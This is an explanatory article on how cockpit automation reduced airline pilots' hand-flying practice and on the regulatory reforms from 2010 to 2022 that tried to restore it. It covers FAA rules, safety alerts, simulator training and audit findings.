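The Air France 447 copilots had almost never flown an airliner by hand at high altitude. Gaps like theirs were the unplanned result of decisions that airlines, manufacturers, regulators and airspace planners made separately over about thirty years, each for a good reason. Together, these decisions left pilots with a few minutes of hand-flying at the start and end of a flight, some of it optional.

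### Training and airline policy

One pilot described in Flying magazine how he moved from the Boeing 727 to the 767. To get his airline job, he had flown a simulator approach on raw data, without even a flight director. On the 767 course, the airline encouraged pilots to use every part of the autopilot and flight director more than they flew by hand, and to reduce automation only when it seemed to conflict with the task. During a simulated engine failure, he could not get the control panel and autothrottle to do what he wanted, so he disconnected everything and landed by hand, "not so gracefully".

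This emphasis made sense for a new kind of aircraft, because the first 767 pilots already knew how to fly by hand and needed practice with the flight management system (FMS). Young and colleagues also describe training as a major financial burden, and report that courses taught pilots which buttons to press and left the rest to experience on passenger flights. Extra raw-data practice would have competed for the same hours. The case for emphasizing the FMS weakened once airlines began hiring pilots who had flown little except automated aircraft, but the courses still had to fit the same budgets.

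Airlines also wrote the preference into policy. By 2006, according to Young and colleagues, many required pilots to use automation as fully as possible, while others left the choice to the crew. In their study, 59 percent of pilots with experience of computerised cockpits used automatic modes at least frequently on departures and approaches, the parts of a flight that would otherwise give them the most practice at flying by hand. Young and colleagues thought company policy might be one reason.

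The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found the same range of policies in its interviews, from letting pilots use whatever level of automation they considered appropriate to requiring the highest level possible in the circumstances. Policies differed markedly even among airlines that flew the same type of aircraft with the same manufacturer's guidance, so the equipment alone did not determine them. Airlines that preferred automation argued that it flew more precisely and reduced pilots' workload. One airline instead had its pilots fly precision approaches by hand, using a head-up display, rather than land automatically, and found that they were more engaged.

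Rising fuel prices made precise flying worth a lot of money. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper by Wiener and Curry (1980), reports that a gallon of jet fuel cost about 38 cents in 1978 and 70 cents by the end of 1979. It cites an analysis of a major US airline in which a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 percent, which implies a fuel bill nearly eight times the airline's profit (0.23 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 7.7). Wiener and Curry thought that automation in the cockpit and in air traffic control could easily save the 3 percent. An airline that had paid for the equipment had little reason to let pilots leave it off.

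### Regulators and airspace planners

Since May 1997, an exception has let airline crews engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 120-67; Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997) set out how an airline could get permission, which an FAA inspector had to write into the airline's operating approval. If the FAA had not published an evaluation of the aircraft type, the minimum height could not be lower than 200 feet. The FAA reasoned that autopilots had improved, and that using them at low altitude could reduce workload, noise and cost and make flying safer. It also suggested that an autopilot might eventually fly from the start of the take-off.

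The new rule by itself barely reduced pilots' practice at flying by hand. An airliner climbing at 2,500 feet per minute takes about seven seconds to get from 200 feet to 500. A pilot who flies by hand to 10,000 feet at that rate gets four minutes of practice, and the circular let pilots decide whether to use the autopilot. Airline policy and habit therefore mattered far more than the legal minimum. But none of the training topics in the circular covered maintaining manual flying skills.

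In cruise, regulators had a stronger reason to favour the autopilot. Altimeters measure air pressure, which changes less with each foot at high altitude, so a given error in pressure becomes a larger error in height. Controllers therefore used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet. Better altimeters and autopilots allowed ICAO and national regulators to halve that distance, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997, then in Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005. This added six cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so more aircraft could fly near their most economical height.

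For newer aircraft, the US standard requires an automatic system that can hold altitude within 65 feet. A pilot could not be expected to hold altitude that accurately for hours, and an error could put the aircraft close to another. But the rule removed almost every chance to handle an airliner in thin air on a real flight, which left the simulator as the only place to practise.

Satellite-based routes did something similar for climbs, descents and approaches. The FAA introduced them as part of NextGen, its programme for modernising US airspace, and Europe has an equivalent programme. Older routes ran from one ground beacon to the next, but satellite positioning lets designers put a route almost anywhere, for example around a mountain. On some routes, aircraft must also meet a set standard of accuracy. A required performance of 0.3, for instance, means staying within 0.3 nautical miles of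 the centreline for at least 95 percent of flying time.

These routes can shorten flights, reduce radio traffic and provide vertical guidance at runways that had none, which makes crashes into terrain less likely. But designers had to fit many of them into existing airspace, alongside aircraft with older equipment. Some arrivals therefore have several speed limits, short legs between turns, and waypoints with both a minimum and a maximum altitude. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warned that such procedures may require the autopilot and autothrust, leaving pilots fewer chances to fly manually. Selecting and checking a complicated arrival in the FMS could also keep a pilot looking down for more than a minute.

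As the routes changed, skills that the industry had once considered typical became "basic or reversionary", according to the working group. That meant pilots fell back on them when something better was unavailable. Approaches without vertical guidance, for example, were once very common, but by 2013 crews flew them only when they had to. Pilots still needed the old skills as well as the new ones, but ordinary flights no longer gave them practice in the old ones.

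### Warnings from 1976 onwards

Researchers had raised the problem before the 767 flew. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of earlier research, describes two articles by Edwards. In 1976 he complained that designers tended to automate whatever they could, whether or not it was desirable. A year later he asked how pilots would keep their manual skill with only occasional practice, especially those without long experience of older equipment. He also asked whether pilots would fly worse if a failure suddenly put them back in control.

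Wiener and Curry gave the best-known early warning about cockpit automation in 1980. They wrote that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be, and that there was "some reason to believe" cockpit automation had already passed its best point. They argued that automation could cause errors as well as prevent them.

Their most striking example is the crash of a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, after take-off from Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device that detected a loss of power and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to stop pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A broken hydraulic hose triggered it on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still providing thrust, and people died when the aircraft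 came down in the Pacific.

One crash cannot show that such devices do more harm than good, and Wiener and Curry did not claim it did. They judged the ground-proximity warning system very favourably despite its false alarms, because crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since Congress required it in 1974. They also expected cockpit automation to be a very good investment, but they objected to the assumption that automating a task always makes it safer.

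They had less evidence for a loss of flying skill. They knew of no accident or incident in which anyone had cited it as a factor, but training staff had noticed it. Copilots on highly automated wide-body jets were moving to older, narrow-body aircraft to become captains, and some arrived out of practice. One training manager reported that good copilots became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the Lockheed L-1011. His airline doubled route training for copilots moving from the L-1011 to the Boeing 707.

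Other airlines asked copilots to switch off the automatic systems for a while before starting the course, and those who reported the problem thought this had solved it. Many pilots also practised flying by hand on their own initiative. These remedies worked partly because moving to older aircraft exposed the loss of manual skill. As airlines retired those aircraft, fewer pilots had to make a move that would reveal it.

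In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, a captain and instructor at American Airlines, gave a lecture that pilots still share as "Children of the Magenta", named for the magenta line that marks the programmed route on the map display. Vanderburgh warned that pilots were becoming dependent on the automation and kept reprogramming it when they should have been flying. He told them to choose the level of automation that suited the task, even if that meant disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle. The lecture drew on training experience at an airline that flew automated aircraft, not on a controlled study.

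Pilots as a group were less worried. In a survey that Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation published in 1998, most did not think automation had gone too far, according to Gawron. First officers were more likely than captains to favour it, especially in an emergency. But the pilots also reported trouble selecting modes and knowing which was active, and some said they had fallen asleep from boredom. Despite these problems, most pilots still accepted the automation they used every day, so they were not pressing airlines to reduce it.

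### The FAA's 1996 report

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The pilots had accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while they pushed the nose down to continue the approach. The aircraft pitched up until it stalled.

According to the journalist David Learmount, the Nagoya crash finally led the FAA to set up a review. RVS's *The FAA Human Factors Team Report*, a web page by a German research group, also cites the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, and an incident involving one of the airline's MD-83s in Connecticut, both in late 1995. But FlightGlobal dates the start of the review to October 1994, so these events can only have added to its urgency.

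The team included people from the FAA and NASA, and others nominated by European regulators. Its report, the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), concluded that the problem extended beyond any one manufacturer, aircraft type, airline or region. Pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved, as Learmount reported at the time. They also disagreed widely about whether to use it or switch it off in unusual situations. Most said they had learned to handle it mainly on the job, which took about a year.

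According to the team, these weaknesses arose because designers, airlines and regulators did not communicate enough, knew too little about human performance, and lacked good ways to test for it. Their processes also took too little account of cultural differences. The report made 51 recommendations, which the British regulator was considering the following January, according to Hansard (1997), the UK parliamentary record.

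In 2006 the FAA and the industry began studying how much had changed (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). Seven years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group published the resulting report, which lists what had happened to each recommendation.

| 1996 recommendation | Position in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Review all airliner autopilots for hazardous behaviour | Completed; the results went into new certification rules in 2006 |
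| Check new cockpit designs for features that lead pilots into error | US regulations and guidance published |
| Standardise controls, mode names and displays | "Isn't really being addressed" for airliners |
| Require airlines to give guidance on when to engage and disengage the autopilot | An airline association had written a model training programme |
| Reassess pilot training, including basic airmanship | A rewrite of the training rules was under way |
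| Reassess how much recent practice long-haul pilots need | "Various activities" had addressed it |

The working group marked only four of the 51 simply as completed, although it described substantial progress on others. It carried 28 into its new recommendations, including the last four in the table. Regulators had done more about equipment than about pilots' practice. One likely reason is that design rules apply mainly to new aircraft, while extra training costs every airline money each year.

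### Why the change was hard to see

Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations in its annual accident statistics. The first includes early jets such as the Boeing 707, and the second has better autopilots and autothrottles. The third has electronic displays and a flight management system, and the fourth adds fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. Boeing's annual summary, which lists accidents by aircraft type, shows broadly the same improvement. The 737 MAX is an exception, with two fatal crashes in its first two years.

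This pattern is good evidence that newer airliners are safer, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from automation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group attributed the low accident rate to many things, including more reliable engines, terrain and collision warnings, envelope protection, better simulators, and training in how crews work together. Newer aircraft usually have several of these. Older aircraft also got terrain warnings, so the warnings lowered the accident rate of more than one generation.

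The causes of the improvement in US airline safety are hard to separate. In 1998 the government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the fatality rate of US airline travel by 80 percent by 2007. It reported a fall of 83 percent. If terrain warnings, better engines and crew training had each removed 45 percent of the remaining risk, they would together have left 0.55³, or about 17 percent, of the original risk. That would explain the whole fall without any contribution from autopilots. How much each factor actually contributed is unknown, though automation probably did contribute.

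Comparing accident rates across aircraft generations does not show whether pilots should fly by hand more often, because crews of every generation used autopilots for long periods. If automation prevented ten accidents and the loss of manual skill caused two, the total would still fall by eight, and nobody could identify those two from the overall rate.

Investigators could examine accidents individually, but the labels for pilots' errors had changed. Tuning the wrong beacon while the autopilot was steering a 707 counted as a navigation error, whereas entering the wrong waypoint in a newer aircraft's flight management system counted as an automation error. A count of automation errors could therefore rise partly because people had begun to classify similar mistakes differently.

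The people who told the working group that manual flying skill was declining had little evidence to offer because airlines did not usually measure it directly. Many trainers thought the regular simulator checks were a poor substitute. Pilots knew the hand-flown exercises in advance and repeated them year after year, so a pass might show only that they could fly those exercises. When the Office of Inspector General reported in 2016, most of the airlines it had visited still did not measure autopilot use.

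The falling accident rate also made it harder to act on the warnings. Regulators normally have to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its cost, and the working group noted that this had become very difficult with so few accidents left to prevent.

### Was this normalization of deviance?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. The term means that people in an organisation come to accept a departure from their own standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. When boosters came back from successful flights with damaged seals, engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. According to Vaughan, they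 mostly followed NASA's review procedures and did not think they were breaking rules.

For the term to fit cockpit automation, there has to have been a standard that people departed from.

| Practice | Earlier standard | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off | A minimum height in US regulations | The FAA changed the rule openly |
| Flying 1,000 feet apart at high altitude | 2,000 feet | Regulators changed the rule and required better equipment |
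| Using automation as fully as possible | No general minimum for hand-flying in cruise or on approach | Airlines set their own policies |
| Skipping cross-checks of FMS entries | Airline procedures that require them | Pilots departed from the procedures |
| Landing from an unstabilised approach | A rule to abandon the landing | Pilots departed from the rule |

Vaughan's term clearly fits the last two practices. Crews skipped cross-checks so often that observers in the Line Operations Safety Audit sometimes rated a crew highly just for making the required ones. The working group compared these checks to seat belts, which people can leave off on many journeys before they need them. Unstabilised approaches followed the same pattern and nearly always ended safely.

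The changes in height and separation rules are different because regulators made them in public, gave their reasons, and set conditions on the equipment. Critics can argue that the regulators underestimated the harm to pilots' skill, but following the new standard is still not deviant. Most airline policies were not deviant either, because no rule said how much of a flight a pilot should fly by hand.

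Manual skill is a harder case because the official standard had not fallen. Pilots still had to show that they could fly by hand to keep their licences. But the working airline pilots in Gillen's study averaged below that standard when flying on raw data. If his results are typical, many pilots had drifted below a standard that the usual checks did not fully test. This resembles Vaughan's case in one respect, since routine success hid the problem.

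The shuttle case differs from the airline case because the shuttle engineers could see the damaged seals after a flight. An airline that did not measure raw-data flying had no such evidence to explain away. When evidence did appear, as with the L-1011 first officers who moved to the 707, the airline responded with more training. US rules required each pilot to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but a pilot could meet that requirement and still use the autopilot for nearly everything in between.

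## Rules and guidance that brought back manual flying

Between 2010 and 2022, regulators required airlines to train pilots in several kinds of manual flying and advised them to let pilots fly by hand more often on passenger flights. The FAA can penalise a US airline for breaking a rule but not for declining to follow advice.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | US law ordering new rules on pilot training | Binding on the FAA |
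| January 2013 | FAA safety alert encouraging manual flight | Advisory |
| 2013 | European bulletin on manual flight | Advisory |
| November 2013 | FAA rule on stall, upset and manual-flight training | Binding on US airlines, with most training due by March 2019 |
| 2014 | ICAO standards on upset training | Binding on member states, which can declare differences |
| May 2017 | Second FAA safety alert | Advisory |
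| December 2019 | EU upset course for new airline pilots | Binding |
| November 2022 | FAA circular on flightpath management | Advisory |

### Colgan 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, with the autopilot on. Neither pilot noticed that the speed was falling. An NTSB letter written after the accident explained that a red and black bar beside this aircraft's airspeed scale marks speeds that are too low, and that the stick shaker starts when the speed reaches the top of the bar. When the shaker started, the autopilot disconnected and the captain pulled the control column back instead of pushing it forward. The aircraft stalled and hit a house about five nautical miles from the airport. According to the NTSB, all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died.

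The investigators found no sign that the aircraft had failed, and ice had reduced its performance only slightly, so it was still flyable when the stall warning began. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) reproduces their conclusion that the captain caused the stall by pulling on the column. The crew had monitored badly while the autopilot was flying, and the captain then made the wrong manual input when it disconnected. Both pilots were qualified under the rules of the time, which made the rules an obvious target for reform.

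### The 2010 law and the 2013 rule

The FAA had been working on new training rules since 2004, and had published a proposal a month before the crash. Congress then made part of that work compulsory through the *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010*, which became law on 1 August 2010. The act ordered the FAA to require training in recognising, avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets, and extra training for pilots who had performed poorly. The FAA had one year to propose the stall and upset rules and three years to complete them, according to a summary by ARSA, a trade association. The FAA met the first deadline and missed the second by about three months.

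The law also led to a July 2013 rule requiring first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already had to. That certificate normally requires 1,500 flying hours. The FAA argued that this raised the knowledge and skill of new airline pilots. However, total flying hours did not predict handling skill among the working airline pilots whom Ebbatson tested.

The FAA published the main training rule in November 2013. According to FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the agency put off a much larger reorganisation of its training rules because finishing it would have delayed the most urgent parts. The rule calls the new exercises "extended envelope training", since several of them take the aircraft to the edge of normal flight or beyond it. The current text, in eCFR's *Pilots*, requires every airline pilot to practise:

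- slow flight by hand
- flight by hand without reliable airspeed
- an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recovery from an upset
- recovery from a bounced landing
- recovery from a full stall, and from the activation of a stick pusher if the aircraft has one

Pilots must repeat the bounced-landing exercise every 36 months and the other exercises every 24, all in one of the more advanced classes of full flight simulator. An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask to use another method, but it must document the shortage, and each exemption lasts at most 12 months.

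Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, ten years and one month after the crash. Pilots already serving on that date had another 12 months to complete the recurrent training, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

The hand-flown departure and arrival is the only requirement in Section 121.423 that resembles an ordinary flight, and pilots can meet it in a simulator once every two years. The section sets no minimum for hand-flying on passenger flights.

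Monitoring became a legal duty at the same time. Under section 121.544, in eCFR's *Flight Operations*, a pilot who is seated at the controls but not flying must carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual, so the strength of this duty depends on what each airline writes. The 2013 rule also required airlines to include monitoring in their simulator scenarios. An amendment in June 2024 removed the expired 2019 deadline from section 121.544 but did not change the duty.

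To justify the rule, the FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009, with 601 deaths in total, that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Colgan 3407, American Airlines 587 and USAir 427 account for 447 of those deaths. The USAir crash is a doubtful example, because the rudder most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The list also includes a take-off from the wrong runway and a loss of control in a gusty crosswind. The FAA therefore justified the rule mainly as protection against rare emergencies, and only partly as a remedy for overuse of the autopilot.

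### How a simulator stall exercise runs

The instructor might start with the simulated aircraft at 35,000 feet, the autopilot on and the thrust set too low. As the speed falls, the autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude. The pilot watches the speed and pitch change until the stick shaker starts. In a stall-prevention exercise, the pilot recovers at the first sign of an approaching stall. For a full stall, the instructor has the pilot keep pulling back after the warning until the aircraft shakes heavily and the nose or a wing drops despite the pilot's inputs.

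The standard recovery has six steps:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle.
2. Push the nose down until the stall warning stops, and trim if necessary.
3. Level the wings.
4. Adjust the thrust.
5. Retract the speedbrakes, the panels on the wings that add drag.
6. Return to the intended path.

Lowering the nose comes before adding thrust because it reduces the angle of attack, which ends the stall. Engines mounted under the wings also tend to push the nose up when their thrust increases, and at high altitude they have little thrust to spare. Older training often rewarded pilots for losing as little height as possible, which encouraged them to hold the nose up and rely on power.

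The height is the price of the speed. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that has to accelerate from 200 to 230 metres per second must descend by:

(230² − 200²) ÷ (2 × 9.81) ≈ 660 metres, or about 2,200 feet

A pilot who tries to lose only 200 feet can't recover that much speed. The actual altitude loss is usually larger, because the aircraft also has to level off.

After the Colgan crash, the NTSB recommended training in stalls that were fully developed, came unexpectedly and involved the autopilot disconnecting. The rule fully satisfies only the first recommendation. It requires "instructor-guided hands on experience" of a full stall, so the pilot normally knows one is coming. This can teach how a stall feels and how to recover, but it is a poor test of whether a pilot would recognise a stall. The Air France 447 copilots had also practised stalls they knew were coming. Airlines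 can add surprise stall warnings to other simulator sessions, and since 2012 the FAA has published guidance on responding to unexpected warnings.

### Where simulators mislead

A simulator uses a mathematical model to calculate how the aircraft responds, and engineers build that model largely from flight-test data. They have plenty of data for normal flight but much less for an airliner deep in a stall. A simulator can therefore be accurate up to the stall warning and wrong beyond it, while looking just as convincing. The FAA started work on a separate rule to set standards for how simulators reproduce full stalls, icing and upsets.

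Simulators also can't reproduce the sustained force of a recovery. In a recovery at 1.5 g, pilots in a real aircraft feel 50% heavier than normal for several seconds. To reproduce this for just two seconds, a simulator would have to accelerate upwards at 4.9 metres per second squared and travel nearly 10 metres. Its legs allow far less than that, so it can reproduce only the first jolt. A pilot who has only recovered in a simulator may therefore not know what a real pull feels like, and could pull too hard or not hard enough.

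A training exercise can teach a dangerous habit. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of another aircraft soon after leaving New York. The first officer responded with such large rudder inputs that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died, five of them on the ground. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's upset training could have given him an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does and taught him control inputs that would have a very different effect in the real aircraft. The rudder's design also contributed to the accident.

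The 2013 rule requires upset training to emphasise early action with the primary controls, and it requires instructors to learn the limits of their simulator's motion and data. Instructors need to know these limits because a pilot in a simulator usually can't tell whether a surprising response comes from the aircraft's aerodynamics or from a gap in the model.

### The safety alerts of 2013 and 2017

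Airlines could change how pilots flew on ordinary flights without waiting for the training rule. On 4 January 2013 the FAA sent them a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the agency warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. Shackelford's *FAA Issues Safety Alert for Operators Order*, a law firm's note, explains that compliance with these alerts is voluntary.

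The FAA followed this in May 2017 with a more detailed alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, based on the work of an advisory committee on airline training. It recommends that pilots fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and possibly an entire flight where practical and permitted. It also recommends practising with different combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. The captain decides each time whether hand-flying is suitable, after considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

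Flying whole departures and arrivals by hand would noticeably increase pilots' practice. At an average of 2,000 feet per minute, climbing to 29,000 feet and descending again takes about 29 minutes. If pilots now fly by hand for about three minutes on a flight, hand-flying the full climb and descent once a month would add around five hours a year. A short-haul pilot on the lower estimate of 7.5 hours a year would get about two-thirds more practice, and a long-haul pilot on 1.4 hours would get more than four times as much as now.

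The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against monthly quotas for manual flying unless scientific evidence supports them. No study has established how many hours a pilot needs, and a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad conditions to meet a quota. But without a quota, an airline can adopt the FAA's recommended wording and still have pilots who hardly ever disconnect the autopilot. An airline could reduce this problem by recording how much each pilot flies by hand, without setting a target.

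### The 2022 circular: what airlines should change

The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* brought manual flying, automation, monitoring and energy management into one document. The FAA published a draft in February 2022. In *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, Werfelman (2022) wrote that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The final version followed in November, nine years after the PARC/CAST working group recommended new guidance on managing automation.

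The circular states that it does not have the force of law. It describes one acceptable way to meet the binding training rules, and airlines can propose others. It probably has more influence than a safety alert, because an airline needs FAA approval for its training programme and following the agency's own method is the easiest way to get it. But no airline has to adopt the advice on passenger flights.

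The FAA recommends that airline policy start from the principles that managing the flightpath is the whole crew's highest priority and that every pilot must know where the aircraft should be going and be fully able to fly it there by hand. It advises airlines not to require automation so strictly that pilots lose practice in manual flying. The FAA says a policy that covers only how to use automation can wrongly place responsibility for the flightpath on the equipment. It recommends basing policy on the flightpath instead and treating hand-flying and automation as different ways to control it.

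The advice on line flying (ordinary passenger flights) largely repeats the 2017 alert but adds more on long-haul crews, whose extra pilots are often away from the controls during take-off and landing. Airlines should make sure that these pilots regularly manage the flightpath by hand, and plan how pilots regain their skills after an absence.

The FAA also wants simulator training to become less predictable, because pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises in advance. One suggested alternative is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from controllers. The pilot has to plan the descent and manage the speed, which the automation would otherwise do.

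The same reasoning applies to checks. If an examiner starts a visual approach when the aircraft is already lined up and has its landing gear and flaps down, the check covers little more than hand-eye skill. The FAA recommends starting during the descent. When the simulated fault is a trim motor that runs by itself, the FAA recommends continuing the exercise until the pilots have landed, instead of stopping once they have completed the first few steps from memory. These longer exercises are more realistic, but they take more simulator time, and an airline would have to pay for that time or drop something else.

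### Better monitoring and earlier intervention

The circular treats monitoring as part of flying and recommends simple checks of whether the computer's figures make sense. A pilot might compare the planned start of descent with a rule of thumb. Such quick independent estimates are useful because pilots can miss data-entry errors. In one set of reports that the FAA cites, pilots had failed to notice 44 percent of these errors, though that figure doesn't give the rate on ordinary flights.

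Procedures can also distract pilots from the flight. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when controllers were likely to give the crew a new altitude or radio frequency. The announcement left only one pilot following the flight, so the airline dropped it.

The FAA recommends that the pilot monitoring call out a deviation, then suggest a correction, and take control if the pilot flying does not respond. An airline might require the pilot monitoring to take control after two unanswered challenges. On Air France 447, the pilot monitoring told his colleague several times to descend, but they had no agreed point at which he should take over, and having one could have helped.

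The circular also warns that both pilots can end up flying while nobody monitors. The pilot who takes control has usually planned to do so, while the other may still be trying to understand why. The FAA therefore recommends practising the exchange of roles in both directions, including a first officer taking over from a captain.

Pilots are meant to choose the method that suits the situation, and hand-flying is not always the recommended one. If the autopilot rolls left when the pilot expected a right turn, and the power and pitch also begin to rise, the pilot should disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle immediately. If the vertical guidance fails to follow the planned descent, a simpler autopilot mode may be enough. If the guidance switches to an escape manoeuvre after a wind-shear warning, the pilot may do best to leave it alone.

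### "Always controlling the airplane"

The circular is based on a premise given in a footnote, that the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". The FAA defines controlling the flightpath as adjusting the aircraft's trajectory and energy with any suitable combination of manual and automatic inputs. By this definition, a pilot who sets a heading on the panel is controlling the aircraft just as much as one who turns it with the control column. This differs from everyday language, in which a pilot who switches on the autopilot gives it control and later takes control back.

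This redefines authority as responsibility for the result. The pilot flying remains responsible for the whole flight, including when the autopilot is on. A pilot may find it easier to disconnect the autopilot as a change of method than to declare that the automation has failed.

The premise that pilots are always in control is a clear and useful rule for crews, but it does not always describe what happens in a cockpit. On Asiana 214, the pilot flying was responsible for the speed but believed the autothrottle was controlling it, and for more than a minute neither the pilot nor the autothrottle was. The Lion Air pilots were fighting a system they had never heard of. Calling these pilots "in control" throughout would hold them responsible for things they lacked the knowledge or practical ability to control, and could make it easier to blame pilots for a bad design. The premise is fair only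 if manufacturers and airlines give pilots the information, equipment and practice they need to act on it.

### Europe and ICAO

The American, European and international authorities developed upset training partly together, and in 2012 ICAO sponsored seven meetings to align their projects. ICAO added upset training to its international standards in 2014 and published a manual for instructors and regulators. The standards bind airline pilots only once a government has put them into national law.

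Since December 2019, European Union licensing rules have required new pilots to take an advanced upset course before they first qualify on an airliner that needs two pilots. The course includes at least five hours of theory and goes further than the US rule by requiring at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane. A light aeroplane gives pilots the g-forces and some of the fear that are missing in a simulator, though it handles very differently from a jet. The US rule instead requires airline pilots to train in a simulator of the type they fly and repeat the training every two years. This builds habits for a particular aircraft, so it complements the physical experience of training in a light aeroplane.

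Europe, like the FAA, relied on advice for everyday hand-flying. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued a bulletin called *Manual Flight Training and Operations* in 2013, and the FAA listed it as related guidance in its 2017 alert. The United States presented its draft circular to other governments at the ICAO Assembly in September 2022, in ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022). As an information paper, it created no international standard.

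A senior FAA executive described the circular as a first edition that the agency would expand in later years, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance*. The FAA lists the November 2022 edition as active. As of July 2026, the binding text on simulator training had last changed in June 2024.

### Equipment and routes stayed automatic

These measures reversed the direction of training and of official advice on using automation, but airliners kept their autopilots, flight management systems and envelope protections. None of the measures required manufacturers to remove a mode or redesign an autothrottle. The FAA says only that its 2022 circular may be helpful to the companies that design the equipment.

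The 2013 alert encouraged manual flying but also told airlines to make sure pilots knew when a procedure required the autopilot. It suggested practising outside the airspace, starting at 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Flying an "entire flight" by hand is therefore realistic mainly on short flights that stay below that height. On other jet flights, pilots can practise only during the climb and descent.

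The FAA expects future routes to require more precision, so in its circular it asks airlines to teach energy management. This means planning how speed, height, thrust and drag will change together. Pilots need this skill to fly a descent by hand and to notice in time when the autopilot is going to miss the next speed or altitude limit.

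## Whether the training reforms worked

For the reforms to work, airlines had to adopt them, pilots had to use the autopilot less, and the extra practice had to improve their flying. The most direct evidence concerns airlines' training and comes mostly from government auditors.

### What auditors found at nine airlines

Between March 2014 and November 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined how the FAA made sure that airline pilots could monitor the automation and fly without it. The auditors picked nine airlines at random from 81. They interviewed managers at all nine, pilots at eight, and the FAA teams that oversaw them, and they read 19 plans for initial simulator training. Their January 2016 report describes the situation after the FAA's first safety alert on manual flying but before airlines had to comply with the 2013 training rule, so it is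 more useful as a baseline for the reforms than as a test of them.

The auditors chose airlines at random, which kept them from singling out those with a known problem but gave a small charter company the same chance of selection as United. A sample of nine airlines also gives only very rough percentages. If two of the nine have a certain policy, the share among all 81 could be anywhere from under 5 percent to more than half.

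Only five of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered it in crew resource management, a course on teamwork and decision-making in the cockpit, so its absence from a plan does not prove that instructors ignored it. But after the Colgan crash, the NTSB had concluded that pilots needed specific training in active monitoring, which Colgan's course had not provided.

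FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond observing callouts, which a pilot can make without really looking. Industry experts suggested better tests, such as whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. An examiner could introduce either one in a simulator and measure how long the pilot takes to respond.

None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to fly by hand. One airline emphasised hand-flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. Passing the official checks was also weak evidence that a pilot could fly well by hand, because pilots could use automation during them. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the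 chance of a mistake that would count against them.

### How the FAA and Congress responded

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop metrics for training and evaluating pilots in monitoring, and standards for judging whether they got enough training in manual flying. In its December 2015 reply, the FAA declined to make metrics the basis of training and instead offered guidance on the monitoring pilot's duties. It agreed to the recommendation on manual flying but said the new exercises in the 2013 rule already met it.

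Neither answer satisfied the auditors, who left both recommendations open. They objected that an examiner could not judge from a list of duties how well a pilot had performed them, and that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises were sufficient. The second objection is hard to answer, because the FAA's reply included no evidence that one hand-flown departure and arrival every two years is enough to preserve the skill.

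In July 2016 Congress turned much of the auditors' advice into law. Under section 2102 of U.S. Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 190*, the FAA had 180 days to:

- set up a process to verify that airlines train pilots to monitor automation and to control the flightpath without it
- develop metrics or measurable tasks for evaluating monitoring
- give its inspectors guidance on tracking and assessing pilots' manual proficiency
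- give airlines and inspectors guidance on complying with the 2013 rule

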